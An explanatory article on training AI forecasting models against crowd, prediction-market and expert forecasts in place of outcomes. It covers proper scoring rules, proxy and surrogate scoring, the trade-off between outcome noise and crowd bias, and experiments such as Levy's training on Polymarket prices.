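# Training forecasting models on crowd and expert forecasts instead of outcomes

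## What is a proxy label, and why use one?

Forecasting models are programs that take a question about the future and return a probability. Most current ones are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. To train one, the developer compares its answer with a reference answer, called a label, and adjusts the model to narrow the gap. For a forecast, the natural label is what happened, but this is often unavailable because the event is years away or the question will never be settled. Developers then usually substitute a human forecast, called a proxy label, which may be the median forecast of a group with good track records, the price on a prediction market, or the consensus of a panel of experts.

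A crowd can estimate today how likely an event is to happen in 2040, so a model can train on that forecast without waiting for the outcome. But the model is then rewarded for agreeing with people, who may be wrong.

### Questions, outcomes and scores

A forecasting question must be worded precisely enough that someone can later answer it yes or no. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, use the example of whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft into Earth orbit and bring it back by June 2024. The question is dated 12 December 2023, so a fair forecast can use only information from before that day. Resolution is when the answer becomes known and is recorded, in this case 14 March 2024. The recorded answer is called the outcome, and it is 1 for yes and 0 for no. SpaceX succeeded, so the outcome is 1.

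The commonest way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Take a forecast of 0.7. If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for knowing nothing. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles the figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

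The main alternative is the log score:

log score = −[o log f + (1 − o) log(1 − f)]

Once the outcome is known, one of the two terms is zero, so the score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the 0.7 forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The two rules treat confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 99.99%, the Brier score barely rises, while the log score doubles to 9.2. A wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite log score.

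Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, their expected Brier score for reporting f is 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f², which simplifies to (f − 0.7)² + 0.21. Reporting 70% gives 0.21, while reporting 90% or 50% gives 0.25, which is worse. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value for the same person is 0.7 − 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1, so they would score best by claiming certainty. A model trained on that rule would drift to 0% and 100% for the same reason.

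Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) give the general definition of a proper scoring rule in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. S(P, Q) is the expected score when the forecaster announces P and the outcome follows Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by being dishonest.

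The 0.21 left over in the example is the average squared error of a 70% forecast when the event's true probability is exactly 70%. This error remains because the event either happens or it doesn't. The scatter of the 0-or-1 outcome around the true probability is called outcome noise, and it makes a single outcome a poor training label.

Calibration is a different property, which can only be measured over many questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they put at 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To measure calibration, researchers sort forecasts into bins, say five percentage points wide, compare the stated probability in each bin with the share of events that happened, and average the gaps. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. If 30% of questions of some type resolve yes, a person who answers 30% to all of them is perfectly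 calibrated but doesn't distinguish the questions that are likely to resolve yes from the rest.

### Where the human number comes from

Superforecasters are people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The term goes back to the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Each season the project promoted the top 2% of its forecasters. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found that small groups of superforecasters had Brier scores about a fifth lower, and so more accurate, than ordinary crowds three times their size, whether they traded in a market or stated probabilities directly. This accuracy is the reason to use their forecasts as labels.

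To get one number from several people, the simplest method is the median. If five forecasters say 4%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 45%, the label is 12%, and it would still be 12% if the last person had said 90%. The Good Judgment Project did something more elaborate. It kept only the more recent forecasts, took a weighted mean in which the most accurate elite forecaster counted about 13 times as much as a middling one, and then extremised the result, meaning that it pushed the number away from 50% to undo the timidity that averaging produces. The formula for that last step is

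p̂ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

with a = 1.32 for elite teams. Feed in 12% and about 7% comes out. So there isn't really one "superforecaster forecast" for a question. The same people with the same opinions can yield 12% or 7%, depending on the recipe.

A market price needs no such recipe, since trading does the combining. In a prediction market people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of $0.30 reads as a probability of roughly 30%: anyone who thinks the event likelier than that has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. In some markets traders deal with one another. In others they deal with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. The Good Judgment Project's version, which used play money and a $100 payout, set the price of "yes" at

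100 · exp(q_yes/b) / (exp(q_yes/b) + exp(q_no/b))

where q_yes and q_no count the shares traded on each side and b sets how stiff the price is. With b at 250, buying 100 "yes" shares in a fresh market moved the price from $50.00 to $59.87. One modest purchase, ten percentage points. The project took the last price before midnight Pacific time as that day's forecast, so on a quiet question the label could rest on very few trades. Lee and colleagues accordingly suggest giving less weight in training to prices from markets with few participants.

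Expert surveys take the most labour per number. The largest current example is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers who answer five or six questions a month and write out their reasons. Because 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with strong interests in AI, compared with 14% of those invited, the team reweighted the answers to match the invited group. This barely changed the results. The team then took the median for most questions.

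A label based on the median forecast leaves out how much the forecasters disagreed. In 2025, experts on a forecasting panel were asked whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The median expert said 60%, which gives a label of 0.60, but a quarter said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, so the same question can have two labels, one from each group. Each source also makes its own systematic errors, which a model trained on it can learn.

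### Late answers and answers that never come

In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, the median question stayed open for 82 days, and half stayed open for between 40 and 153 days. A developer can wait for the outcomes of questions like these and train on them. But a question-answering system, or oracle, would be most valuable on other kinds of questions, such as what the world will look like in decades, what a proposed policy would do, or whether some large change will turn out to be good.

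As an invented example, suppose that a group of superforecasters gives a median probability of 12% that a fusion power plant will have supplied electricity to a national grid for a full calendar year by the end of 2040. A developer in 2026 who insists on training on the outcome may have to wait fourteen years for it, far beyond the useful life of any model in training today. The question could resolve "yes" earlier, such as in 2036, but it can resolve "no" only at the end of 2040, so questions of this form that have resolved early will all have resolved "yes".

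A forecasting question can take years to resolve even after the event has happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland notes, while discussing the Millennium Prize question, that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, requires two years to pass after publication and general acceptance among mathematicians. On his reading, a proof published tomorrow could not resolve the question for at least two years. For the one problem solved so far, the process took seven years.

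All of these questions resolve late, so the label is a stopgap that can eventually be checked against the outcome. Other questions never resolve, for two different reasons.

One reason to use a proxy label is that a question may depend on a condition that is never met. For example, the fusion question could be conditional on governments multiplying their fusion budgets by ten from 2027. If they don't, the question will have no outcome in 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 (one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years) at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Progress can't be both, so at least one of these forecasts can never be checked against an outcome, even though a policymaker would want to compare the two.

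The other reason is that people don't agree on what would count as an answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. Waiting won't settle that, because people disagree about what "positive" means and how to measure it. Question writers sometimes get around the problem by letting a panel decide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the question about artificial general intelligence resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. This produces a recorded outcome, but that outcome is the panel's later opinion.

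Tight wording can also exclude events that readers care about. The institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median answer was a 50% chance by 2030. In June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not meet the criterion because the models had already been released, but a reader interested in government intervention in general would probably count it as a yes.

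How far anyone can trust the label depends partly on whether the question resolves late or never. If it resolves late, a developer can at least check how the same people did on shorter questions that have resolved. Murphy and colleagues built their panel partly for this. It mixes questions that resolve within months with questions about 2040, so they can see whether accuracy on the near questions goes along with particular views on the far ones. But a good record on 82-day questions is weak evidence about 2040. It is weaker still for questions about 2100, such as those in a 2022 tournament on existential risk that Rose Hadshar wrote up with the institute, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked from June to October. If a question never resolves, nobody can ever check the forecasts against an outcome, and a bias in them could persist in the model indefinitely without anybody noticing.

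### How a forecast enters training

Developers can use the 12% in two ways. In supervised learning, where each training example comes with its answer attached, the 12% is a soft target: a probability in the place where a 0 or a 1 would normally stand. The developer takes the log score and writes the human forecast q where the outcome o was:

loss = −[q log f + (1 − q) log(1 − f)]

With q = 0.12, a model that answers 30% gets a loss of 0.458, while one that answers 12% gets 0.367, the lowest possible. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss across thousands of questions, so its forecasts end up near the typical label for questions it treats as similar.

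In reinforcement learning the developer doesn't supply the answer. The model writes out a whole response, perhaps searching the news and reasoning for several pages, and finishes with a probability. A program converts that last number into a reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely in future. The human forecast now serves as the yardstick inside the reward, for instance

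reward = −(f − q)²

An answer of 30% to the fusion question gets a reward of −0.0324, and an answer of 10% gets −0.0004. This reward trains the model in the searching and reasoning that led to the number. Lee and colleagues want to teach those skills, so they discuss labels mostly as reward signals. They also describe keeping the outcome as the main reward and adding a penalty for straying from the market price. The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

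Now suppose it is 2041, no fusion plant has run for a full year, and the developer trains on the outcome instead of the label. The 30% answer scores −0.09, the 10% answer scores −0.01, and the best possible answer is 0%, compared with 12% under the superforecasters' label. If the superforecasters were right, training on this one outcome pushes the model's forecast too low, and correcting this would take a large number of similar questions, about one in eight of them resolving yes. Lee and colleagues warn that models trained on outcomes for long enough can drift towards 0% and 100%, which they take as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. If the superforecasters were wrong, say because the true chance was 3%, training on their label pushes the model towards 12% however many times the developer repeats it.

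## What does a model learn when it is scored against a forecast?

Training on the fusion question alone would pull a model to the superforecasters' 12%. But a developer trains the model on thousands of questions, and for each one it has only the wording and the articles its search found. Many questions with different labels look much the same on that information, so the model gives them roughly the same forecast.

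Suppose four questions look identical to the model but have labels of 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%. With a squared-difference loss, the best single answer is the mean, 15%, which gives an average loss of 0.00875. An answer of 30% gives 0.03125. With this loss, the mean is the best single answer for any set of labels.

### The model learns the average label

Write x for everything the model sees, f for its forecast and q for the label, as before. E[q | x] is the average label among questions that look like x to the model. Call it q̄. For any one question,

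f − q = (f − q̄) + (q̄ − q)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (f − q̄)², (q̄ − q)² and a cross term, 2(f − q̄)(q̄ − q). Over all the questions that look like x, q̄ − q averages zero, because q̄ is the mean of q. The cross term disappears, which leaves

E[(f − q)² | x] = (f − E[q | x])² + Var(q | x)

The variance of the labels doesn't depend on f, so training can only reduce the other term, which reaches zero at f = E[q | x].

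The log loss has the same minimum. Since q enters that loss only as a multiplier, averaging over look-alike questions just puts q̄ in its place:

expected loss = −[q̄ log f + (1 − q̄) log(1 − f)]

The slope of the log loss in f is (f − q̄) / (f(1 − f)), which is negative below q̄ and positive above it, so the loss is again lowest at f = q̄. In the four-question example, the loss is 0.423 at 15% and 0.484 at 30%. Squared error and log loss are both Bregman divergences, a family of losses, and *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits Banerjee and colleagues with the general result that the mean is the unique best answer for every loss in the family. With enough questions and a flexible enough model, both losses lead to the same final forecasts.

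If the reward is −|f − q| instead, the best answer is the median label, which in the example is any value from 10% to 15%. Some reinforcement-learning methods have a similar effect even when the reward is squared. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes several answers to the same question. The training program then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

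If a model gives two answers, 10% and 20%, their rewards are −0.04 and −0.01 when the label is 30%, and −0.0036 and −0.0016 when the label is 16%. In both cases, rescaling gives the 20% answer +1 and the 10% answer −1, so it keeps only which answer was closer to the label, not how far away the label was. When the model's answers lie close together, this pushes the model towards the median label instead of the mean. The effect is worse with outcomes as labels, because the median outcome of a 15% event is 0.

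### When the average label is the right answer

For questions that look like x, the right answer is the share of them that will resolve yes. The gap between the average label and that share is the conditional bias:

conditional bias = E[q | x] − P(o = 1 | x)

A model that fully minimizes its training loss has exactly this bias, which raises its expected Brier score by the square of the bias. If the superforecasters say 12% on a class of questions where 3% is right, the increase is 0.09², or 0.0081.

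Random error in the labels adds to the variance term but doesn't change which forecast minimizes the expected loss, as long as the errors average zero among questions that look alike. If the errors are typically about 10 percentage points, the average of 100 independent labels is typically off by about one point, and the average of 10,000 by about a tenth of a point.

Outcomes are the noisiest kind of unbiased label. In Levy's example of forecasting whether a die will land on six, the correct forecast of 1/6 never earns the maximum reward.

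A label of 1/6 would fix this, but for real events nobody knows the true probability. Levy therefore used prices from Polymarket, a prediction-market website, on the assumption that prices reflect the available information. Levy also measured success by how close the trained model came to those prices. If the prices had a conditional bias, learning it would have improved the model's score.

Some noise does move the minimum of the expected loss. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proves that the log score no longer rewards the true probability when some outcomes are recorded wrongly. If 2% of answers are flipped at random, events with a true probability of 1% are recorded as "yes" with probability 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02, or almost 3%, and the model learns 3%. These errors don't average zero because rare events usually don't happen, so there are many more false "yes"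 records than false "no" records.

### Learning from a crowd that knows more

Forecasters often know things that the model doesn't, but this doesn't necessarily make their labels misleading. Suppose the task is to predict whether a regulator will approve each of 80 drugs. The model is told only that the company has applied for approval, while the forecasters have also read the trial results. The crowd gives a 90% chance to each of the 20 drugs with strong results and a 30% chance to each of the 60 with weak results. The crowd is well calibrated, so the regulator approves 18 drugs in each group.

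The model can't tell the 20 drugs labelled 90% from the 60 labelled 30%, so it learns the average label, (20 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.3) / 80 = 45%. The regulator approved 36 of the 80 drugs, which is also 45%. So 45% is the correct probability for somebody who knows only that the company has applied.

The agreement holds in general. If z is what the crowd knows beyond x, and the crowd reports the correct probability given both, then

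E[q | x] = E[P(o = 1 | x, z) | x] = P(o = 1 | x)

The second step uses the law of total expectation. Averaging the informed probabilities over everything the model can't see gives the probability based only on what the model can see. So the forecasts of a well-calibrated crowd that knows more than the model are unbiased training targets.

The model is still less accurate than its teacher. In the drug example, the crowd's Brier score is 0.18 and the model's is 0.2475. The difference, 0.0675, is the variance of the labels around 45%, and the model can reduce it only with more information about each drug.

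The result also requires the crowd to account for all the information in the model's input. A crowd that misses some of it can be calibrated over all questions and still be wrong about particular kinds of questions that the model can distinguish.

Suppose the crowd is too timid and says 70% for the strong drugs and 35% for the weak ones. The average label is 43.75%, so a model that can't see the trial results is off by only about one percentage point on average. If the developer then gives the model the results, it learns to forecast 70% when the right forecast is 90%, and 35% when it is 30%. Its Brier score still improves, from 0.248 to 0.192, but accurate labels would have lowered it to 0.180. Conditional bias therefore depends on the model as well as the label, because a model that is better at telling questions apart can copy more of the crowd's mistakes.

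### Proper proxy scoring rules

People who run forecasting tournaments faced a version of this problem before anyone trained language models to forecast. They wanted to know who their best forecasters were before the questions resolved. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, proposed scoring each person against a stand-in for the true probability, which they call a proxy:

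score = 1 − (f − proxy)²

Higher scores are better here. They prove that this rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average value is θ for every true probability θ. The proof uses the same split into a squared distance and a variance. Individual proxy values can be wrong. For example, if the true probability is 30%, a proxy that is 10% half the time and 50% the other half still gives forecasters the right incentive. The outcome itself is also an unbiased proxy, since it is 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, so ordinary scoring is a special case.

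The theorem doesn't provide a way to find an unbiased proxy. Witkowski and colleagues took the mean of the forecasts and extremised it, using the formula from the previous section with an exponent of 2. This had been one of the most accurate simple aggregates in the Good Judgment Project, and the exponent came from earlier seasons. The correction is strong, turning a mean of 12% into 1.8%.

Extremising corrects the mean forecast's underconfidence, but the right exponent depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. In the paper's toy example, two forecasters each see one flip of a biased coin, and the exponent that makes their mean unbiased is about 1.56. If both see the same flip, the exponent is 1. The overlap can't be observed in a real crowd, and the paper acknowledges that any proxy built this way will be slightly biased in practice.

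The test used the tournament's third season, from August 2013 to June 2014. After cleaning, the data contained 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions. The team found 210 pairs of people who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, it set aside 30 shared questions and used their outcomes to identify the better forecaster. It then tried to identify the same person using up to 30 of the pair's other questions, scoring the forecasts against either outcomes or the proxy.

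With 30 questions, scoring against outcomes picked the same person as the questions set aside 71% of the time, and scoring against the proxy did so 65% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from luck in the questions set aside. After correcting for that luck, the team estimated that scoring against outcomes identifies the truly better forecaster 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the proxy.

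With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes, presumably because it is less noisy. With more questions it did worse and seemed to be levelling off at a lower ceiling, as one would expect from a biased proxy. The proxy picked the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for outcomes, so it achieved only 72% of their improvement over a coin toss (23 of 32 points). The paper's figure of about 89% is the ratio of the raw percentages.

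A tournament can compute the proxy on the questions of interest while they are still open. When the team scored people against the proxy on the 30 set-aside questions, the result matched the outcome-based winner 71% of the time, as often as scoring people on the outcomes of 30 other questions did.

This evidence is about ranking people, not training models. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reports another test on people, in which proxy scoring made forecasts of low-probability events more accurate than simply asking did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. The paper reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding reports that nobody can verify, and finds the evidence for them too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

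### Surrogate scoring rules

If the stand-in is biased and the size of its errors is known, the score can cancel them. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, work with a yes/no stand-in z that sometimes differs from the outcome. It has two error rates: e_miss is the chance that z is 0 when the event happens, and e_false is the chance that z is 1 when it doesn't. For any proper score S, the corrected score R is

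R(f, 1) = [(1 − e_false) S(f, 1) − e_miss S(f, 0)] / (1 − e_miss − e_false)

R(f, 0) = [(1 − e_miss) S(f, 0) − e_false S(f, 1)] / (1 − e_miss − e_false)

Averaged over the stand-in's errors, R equals the score that the forecast would have received against the real outcome.

Suppose a research assistant uses news reports to judge whether each event happened, missing 20% of the events that did happen and wrongly reporting 10% of those that didn't. The true Brier scores for a forecast of 0.7 are again 0.09 for a yes and 0.49 for a no. The corrected score is −0.024 when the assistant reports a yes and 0.547 when the assistant reports a no. If the event happened, the expected corrected score is 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09. If it didn't, the expected corrected score is 0.1 × (−0.024) + 0.9 × 0.547 = 0.49. Without the correction, a model trained on the assistant's reports would learn to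 forecast 59% for events with a true probability of 70%.

With the log loss, the correction amounts to training on a label of 1.29 for each reported yes and −0.14 for each reported no. Neither label is a valid probability, but their average across the reports is 70%. They can cause trouble in training because the loss on a single example labeled 1.29 falls without limit as the forecast approaches 100%.

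The correction also makes the score noisier, multiplying its variance by 1 / (1 − e_miss − e_false)², which is about 2 in this example and 25 if both error rates are 40%.

Liu and colleagues' main contribution is a way to estimate the error rates without any outcomes. To score one person, they pick another forecaster at random and use that forecaster's probability to draw a yes or no as a stand-in for the outcome, so a forecast of 30% gives a yes 30% of the time. To estimate the error rates, they draw answers this way from three different forecasters on each question and count how often one randomly chosen answer is a yes, how often a random pair are both yes, and how often all three are.

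Suppose these shares are 22%, 10.6% and 6.94%. That gives three equations in three unknowns: the two error rates and the share of events that happen. One solution is that 20% of events happen, with a miss rate of 30% and a false-yes rate of 10%. The only other solution is its mirror image, in which 80% of events happen and the forecasters are usually wrong. To choose between them, the organiser has to know whether most events happen.

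They tried the method on 14 sets of human forecasts, including four from the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters' surrogate scores rose with their true scores, but with slopes of 0.74 for the Brier score and 0.73 for the log score, where a perfect match would be 1. The surrogate scores therefore understated people's errors. About 40% of the people the method ranked in the top 10% were in the true top 10% by Brier score, four times the share expected by chance. When each question had only four or five forecasts, the method lost much of its advantage, and Witkowski and colleagues' simpler rule reached very high correlations with the true scores on more datasets than the method did.

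### What can't be checked before resolution

A developer can check that a model has learned the average label by comparing its forecasts with labels kept out of training, but this doesn't show whether the average label is right. Suppose superforecasters put a class of questions about 2040 at 12%. The labels and the articles could be the same whether 12% or 3% of the questions will resolve yes, in which case the trained model would be the same too.

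The surrogate method appears to avoid this problem, but only by making more assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume that the questions are independent and similar enough for a forecaster's error rates to be the same on all of them, and that each forecaster reports in the same way throughout. They also assume that forecasters' errors are independent of one another given the outcome.

That last assumption is the hardest to believe, since forecasters often read the same news, and a misleading article can push them all in the same direction. In the extreme case where three forecasters always give the same answer, either 0% or 100%, and are often wrong, the equations still return error rates of zero, because the method treats agreement as accuracy. The paper acknowledges that if forecasters can coordinate on shared side information, no method can guarantee truthful reports without outcomes.

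The correction works only if the stand-in's errors are independent of the model's, given the outcome. A language model that draws on the same articles as the crowd probably shares many of the crowd's errors, which would make its score better than its accuracy warrants.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, accept that it is often difficult or impossible to know how far such assumptions hold, so they tested the scores on data. They used proxy scores, surrogate scores and three other outcome-free methods to select the best forecasters in 14 datasets, then averaged only those people's forecasts. These averages were consistently more accurate than four standard aggregates, so the assumptions need not hold exactly for the scores to be useful. But the questions came from forecasting contests lasting about a year and from quizzes with known answers, such as the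 capitals of US states, not from long-range forecasting.

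## How much faster does a model learn from crowd probabilities than from outcomes?

Once a question has resolved, a developer may be able to train on either the crowd's forecast or the outcome. Outcomes are right on average but very noisy. The crowd's forecasts are much less noisy, but they can all be wrong in the same direction. Which label works better therefore depends on how many similar questions the model trains on.

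### Outcome noise against crowd bias

An event with probability p produces an outcome of 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The average outcome is p, and the variance around it is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of an outcome, p(1 − p), measures its noise, where p is the event's true probability. It peaks at 0.25 for a 50% event and shrinks towards 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. For a 30% event it is 0.21, so a single outcome typically differs from the true probability by √0.21, or about 46 percentage points.

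Now suppose that N questions look alike to a model, which learns their average label. If the outcomes are independent, averaging divides their variance by N. A crowd label has a bias b, which all the labels share, and a random error of typical size s, which differs from question to question. Averaging reduces only the random error, so the expected squared errors are

from outcomes: p(1 − p) / N

from crowd labels: b² + s² / N

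Suppose the crowd's forecasts for 30% events average 35% and scatter by about 5 points around that average. Then b and s are both 0.05, and the two errors are equal when

N = (p(1 − p) − s²) / b² = (0.21 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 = 83

| Comparable questions | Typical error from outcomes | Typical error from crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 14 points | 5.2 points |
| 83 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
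| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 5.0 points |

A model trained on crowd labels is nearly as accurate after ten questions as it will ever be, because almost all its remaining error comes from the crowd's bias. A model trained on outcomes catches up after 83 questions and then keeps improving. If the crowd had no bias, a model would need 84 times as many outcomes as crowd labels to reach any given accuracy (0.21 / 0.0025).

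The break-even point rises to 332 questions if the bias is halved to 2.5 points, and falls to 21 if the bias is doubled to 10 points. In the fusion example, the superforecasters said 12% and the right answer might be 3%. If it is, and the crowd's scatter is again 5 points, outcomes would be the better training data from the fourth comparable question on.

Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation of a SpaceX launch whose chance of success depends on an earlier test. The simulated crowd made both shared and random errors about the probabilities involved. The average of N market prices was closer to the true probability when N was small, and the average of N outcomes was closer when N was large. The more biased the crowd was, the smaller the N at which outcomes became more accurate. Lee and colleagues recommend prices for types of question with few similar examples and outcomes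 for types with many. US presidential elections happen every four years, so 83 of them would take more than three centuries, although elections in other countries help somewhat.

In practice, nobody can count comparable questions this precisely. A language model starts training with some information about the answer to each question, and what it learns on one topic can affect its forecasts on another. If the model is overconfident on every topic, every resolved question is evidence of that, so the number of comparable questions for this error may be the size of the whole training set.

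### Crowd forecasts as a yardstick

Researchers who build benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models, also have to choose between outcomes and crowd probabilities. Autocast, from 2022, consists of already resolved questions from forecasting sites, so researchers could grade models against outcomes. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) objected in *Introducing FORECAST* that Autocast didn't assess how confident a model should be in its forecasts. Their benchmark, FOReCAst, uses crowd forecasts to assess this.

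It contains 2,256 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, each with at least 100 forecasts. For a yes/no question, Yuan and colleagues took the crowd's final forecast before resolution and found P, the probability it gave to what actually happened. They then converted P into a target for the model's confidence:

target = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where t = log₂(P / 0.5)

If the crowd was at 50%, the target is 0.5, but if the crowd gave 90% to the right answer, the target is only 0.70. Even a crowd that was certain and right produces a target of 0.73. The model's grade is the average squared difference between its confidence and the target, so a model that matched the crowd's 90% would score worse than one that answered 70%. The target also depends on the outcome, and it is 0.09 if the crowd gave 90% to the wrong answer.

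Yuan and colleagues set aside 65% of the questions for training but didn't train any models on them, so their results show only how well existing models match this target, not whether training on crowd forecasts works.

### Training on market prices

Levy's 2025 Oxford thesis tested training on both probabilities and outcomes, starting with a task in which Levy knew the true probabilities. The questions were school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. The model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters.

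Levy trained the model in three ways. In the first, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer, which is like having the true probability as a label. In the second, Levy replaced the right answer with a random label of 100 or 0, so a problem with an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of being labeled 100 and was otherwise labeled 0. In the third, a control, the model earned rewards only for using the right answer format.

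The model trained on the right answers solved about 75% of the problems, compared with 67.5% for the control and 65% for the model trained on coin flips. The coin-flip results varied with the flips, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Their average was only one standard deviation below the control, so that difference could be chance, though Levy concluded that coin-flip labels were usually harmful. It was four standard deviations below the model trained on the right answers, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference. Levy's results don't establish his claim that training on true probabilities is orders of magnitude faster, because he compared accuracy after a fixed number of examples and didn't measure how many more coin flips would have closed the gap.

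For real events, Levy used Polymarket prices as soft labels. The training questions were the 512 yes/no markets with the highest trading volume, each with a few paragraphs of news from an AI search tool. The reward was the negative of the log loss from the first section, with the loss capped at 5 per question. Each model went through the questions once, and Levy used the last 128 to measure its progress.

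| Model | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.661 ± 0.023 | 0.415 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.975 ± 0.035 | 0.305 ± 0.007 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.995 ± 0.148 | 0.406 ± 0.275 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 ± 0.10 | (not trained) |

Lower is better, and the ± figures are standard deviations. Levy ran each Qwen size twice. All three sizes outperformed Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet after two or three hours of training on a single GPU.

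Answering 50% to every question gives a loss of 0.693 whatever the prices are. The untrained Qwen models did worse than that, and Claude did only slightly better. A model that answers 0% to a question priced at 50% gets the maximum loss of 5, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to avoid extreme answers.

Larger Qwen models didn't end up consistently better than smaller ones, which Levy attributed to the limited information in the news summaries. For example, one summary wrongly implied that a market on the collapse of a ceasefire between Israel and Iran should resolve yes, and the trained model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%. Another possible reason is that the loss can't reach zero. If a market is at 10%, even a model that copies the price exactly has a loss of 0.325.

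The comparison with Claude has several weaknesses. Levy scored every model against market prices, not outcomes, and only the Qwen models had trained to match those prices. When Levy provided longer summaries, Claude improved significantly more than the small models did. Levy also didn't separate the training and validation questions by date, so the model could have trained on markets related to those in the validation set. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted this but wrote that, in later experience, it hadn't affected results.

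According to the same note, a few summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it, including four of the short summaries behind the table. Levy calculated that these four could change the gap between two models by at most 5 × 4 / 512, or 0.039. If the table's scores cover only the 128 validation questions, the limit is 5 × 4 / 128, or 0.156, in the unlikely case that all four summaries were for those questions. This is still less than the smallest gap between Claude and a trained model, 0.205.

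Levy's attempt to train on real outcomes failed, with the models learning to answer 50% to every question. Levy blamed noise in the outcomes, but this run also used different questions, from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. The models also had to look up old versions of Wikipedia articles instead of getting news summaries. Any of these differences could have caused the failure, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of label mattered. The training method also had a flaw that does much more damage with outcomes than with prices.

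### Why a common training method makes models overconfident

Levy used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method from the previous section that divides a group's rewards by their standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models severely overconfident when they train on chance events.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model gives two answers, 70% and 90%. With a Brier reward, the answers get these rewards:

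- If the event happens, 70% gets −0.09 and 90% gets −0.01.
- If it doesn't, 70% gets −0.49 and 90% gets −0.81.

After subtracting the average, the 90% answer gets +0.04 if the event happens and −0.16 if it doesn't. Its expected value is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training correctly discourages it. But dividing by the standard deviation turns +0.04 into +1 and −0.16 into −1. This makes the penalty for a wrong 90% forecast equal to the reward for a correct one, when it should be much larger. The expected value becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training encourages the overconfident answer.

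If the label were a price of 70%, the 70% answer would get the higher reward every time, so training would favour it with or without the division.

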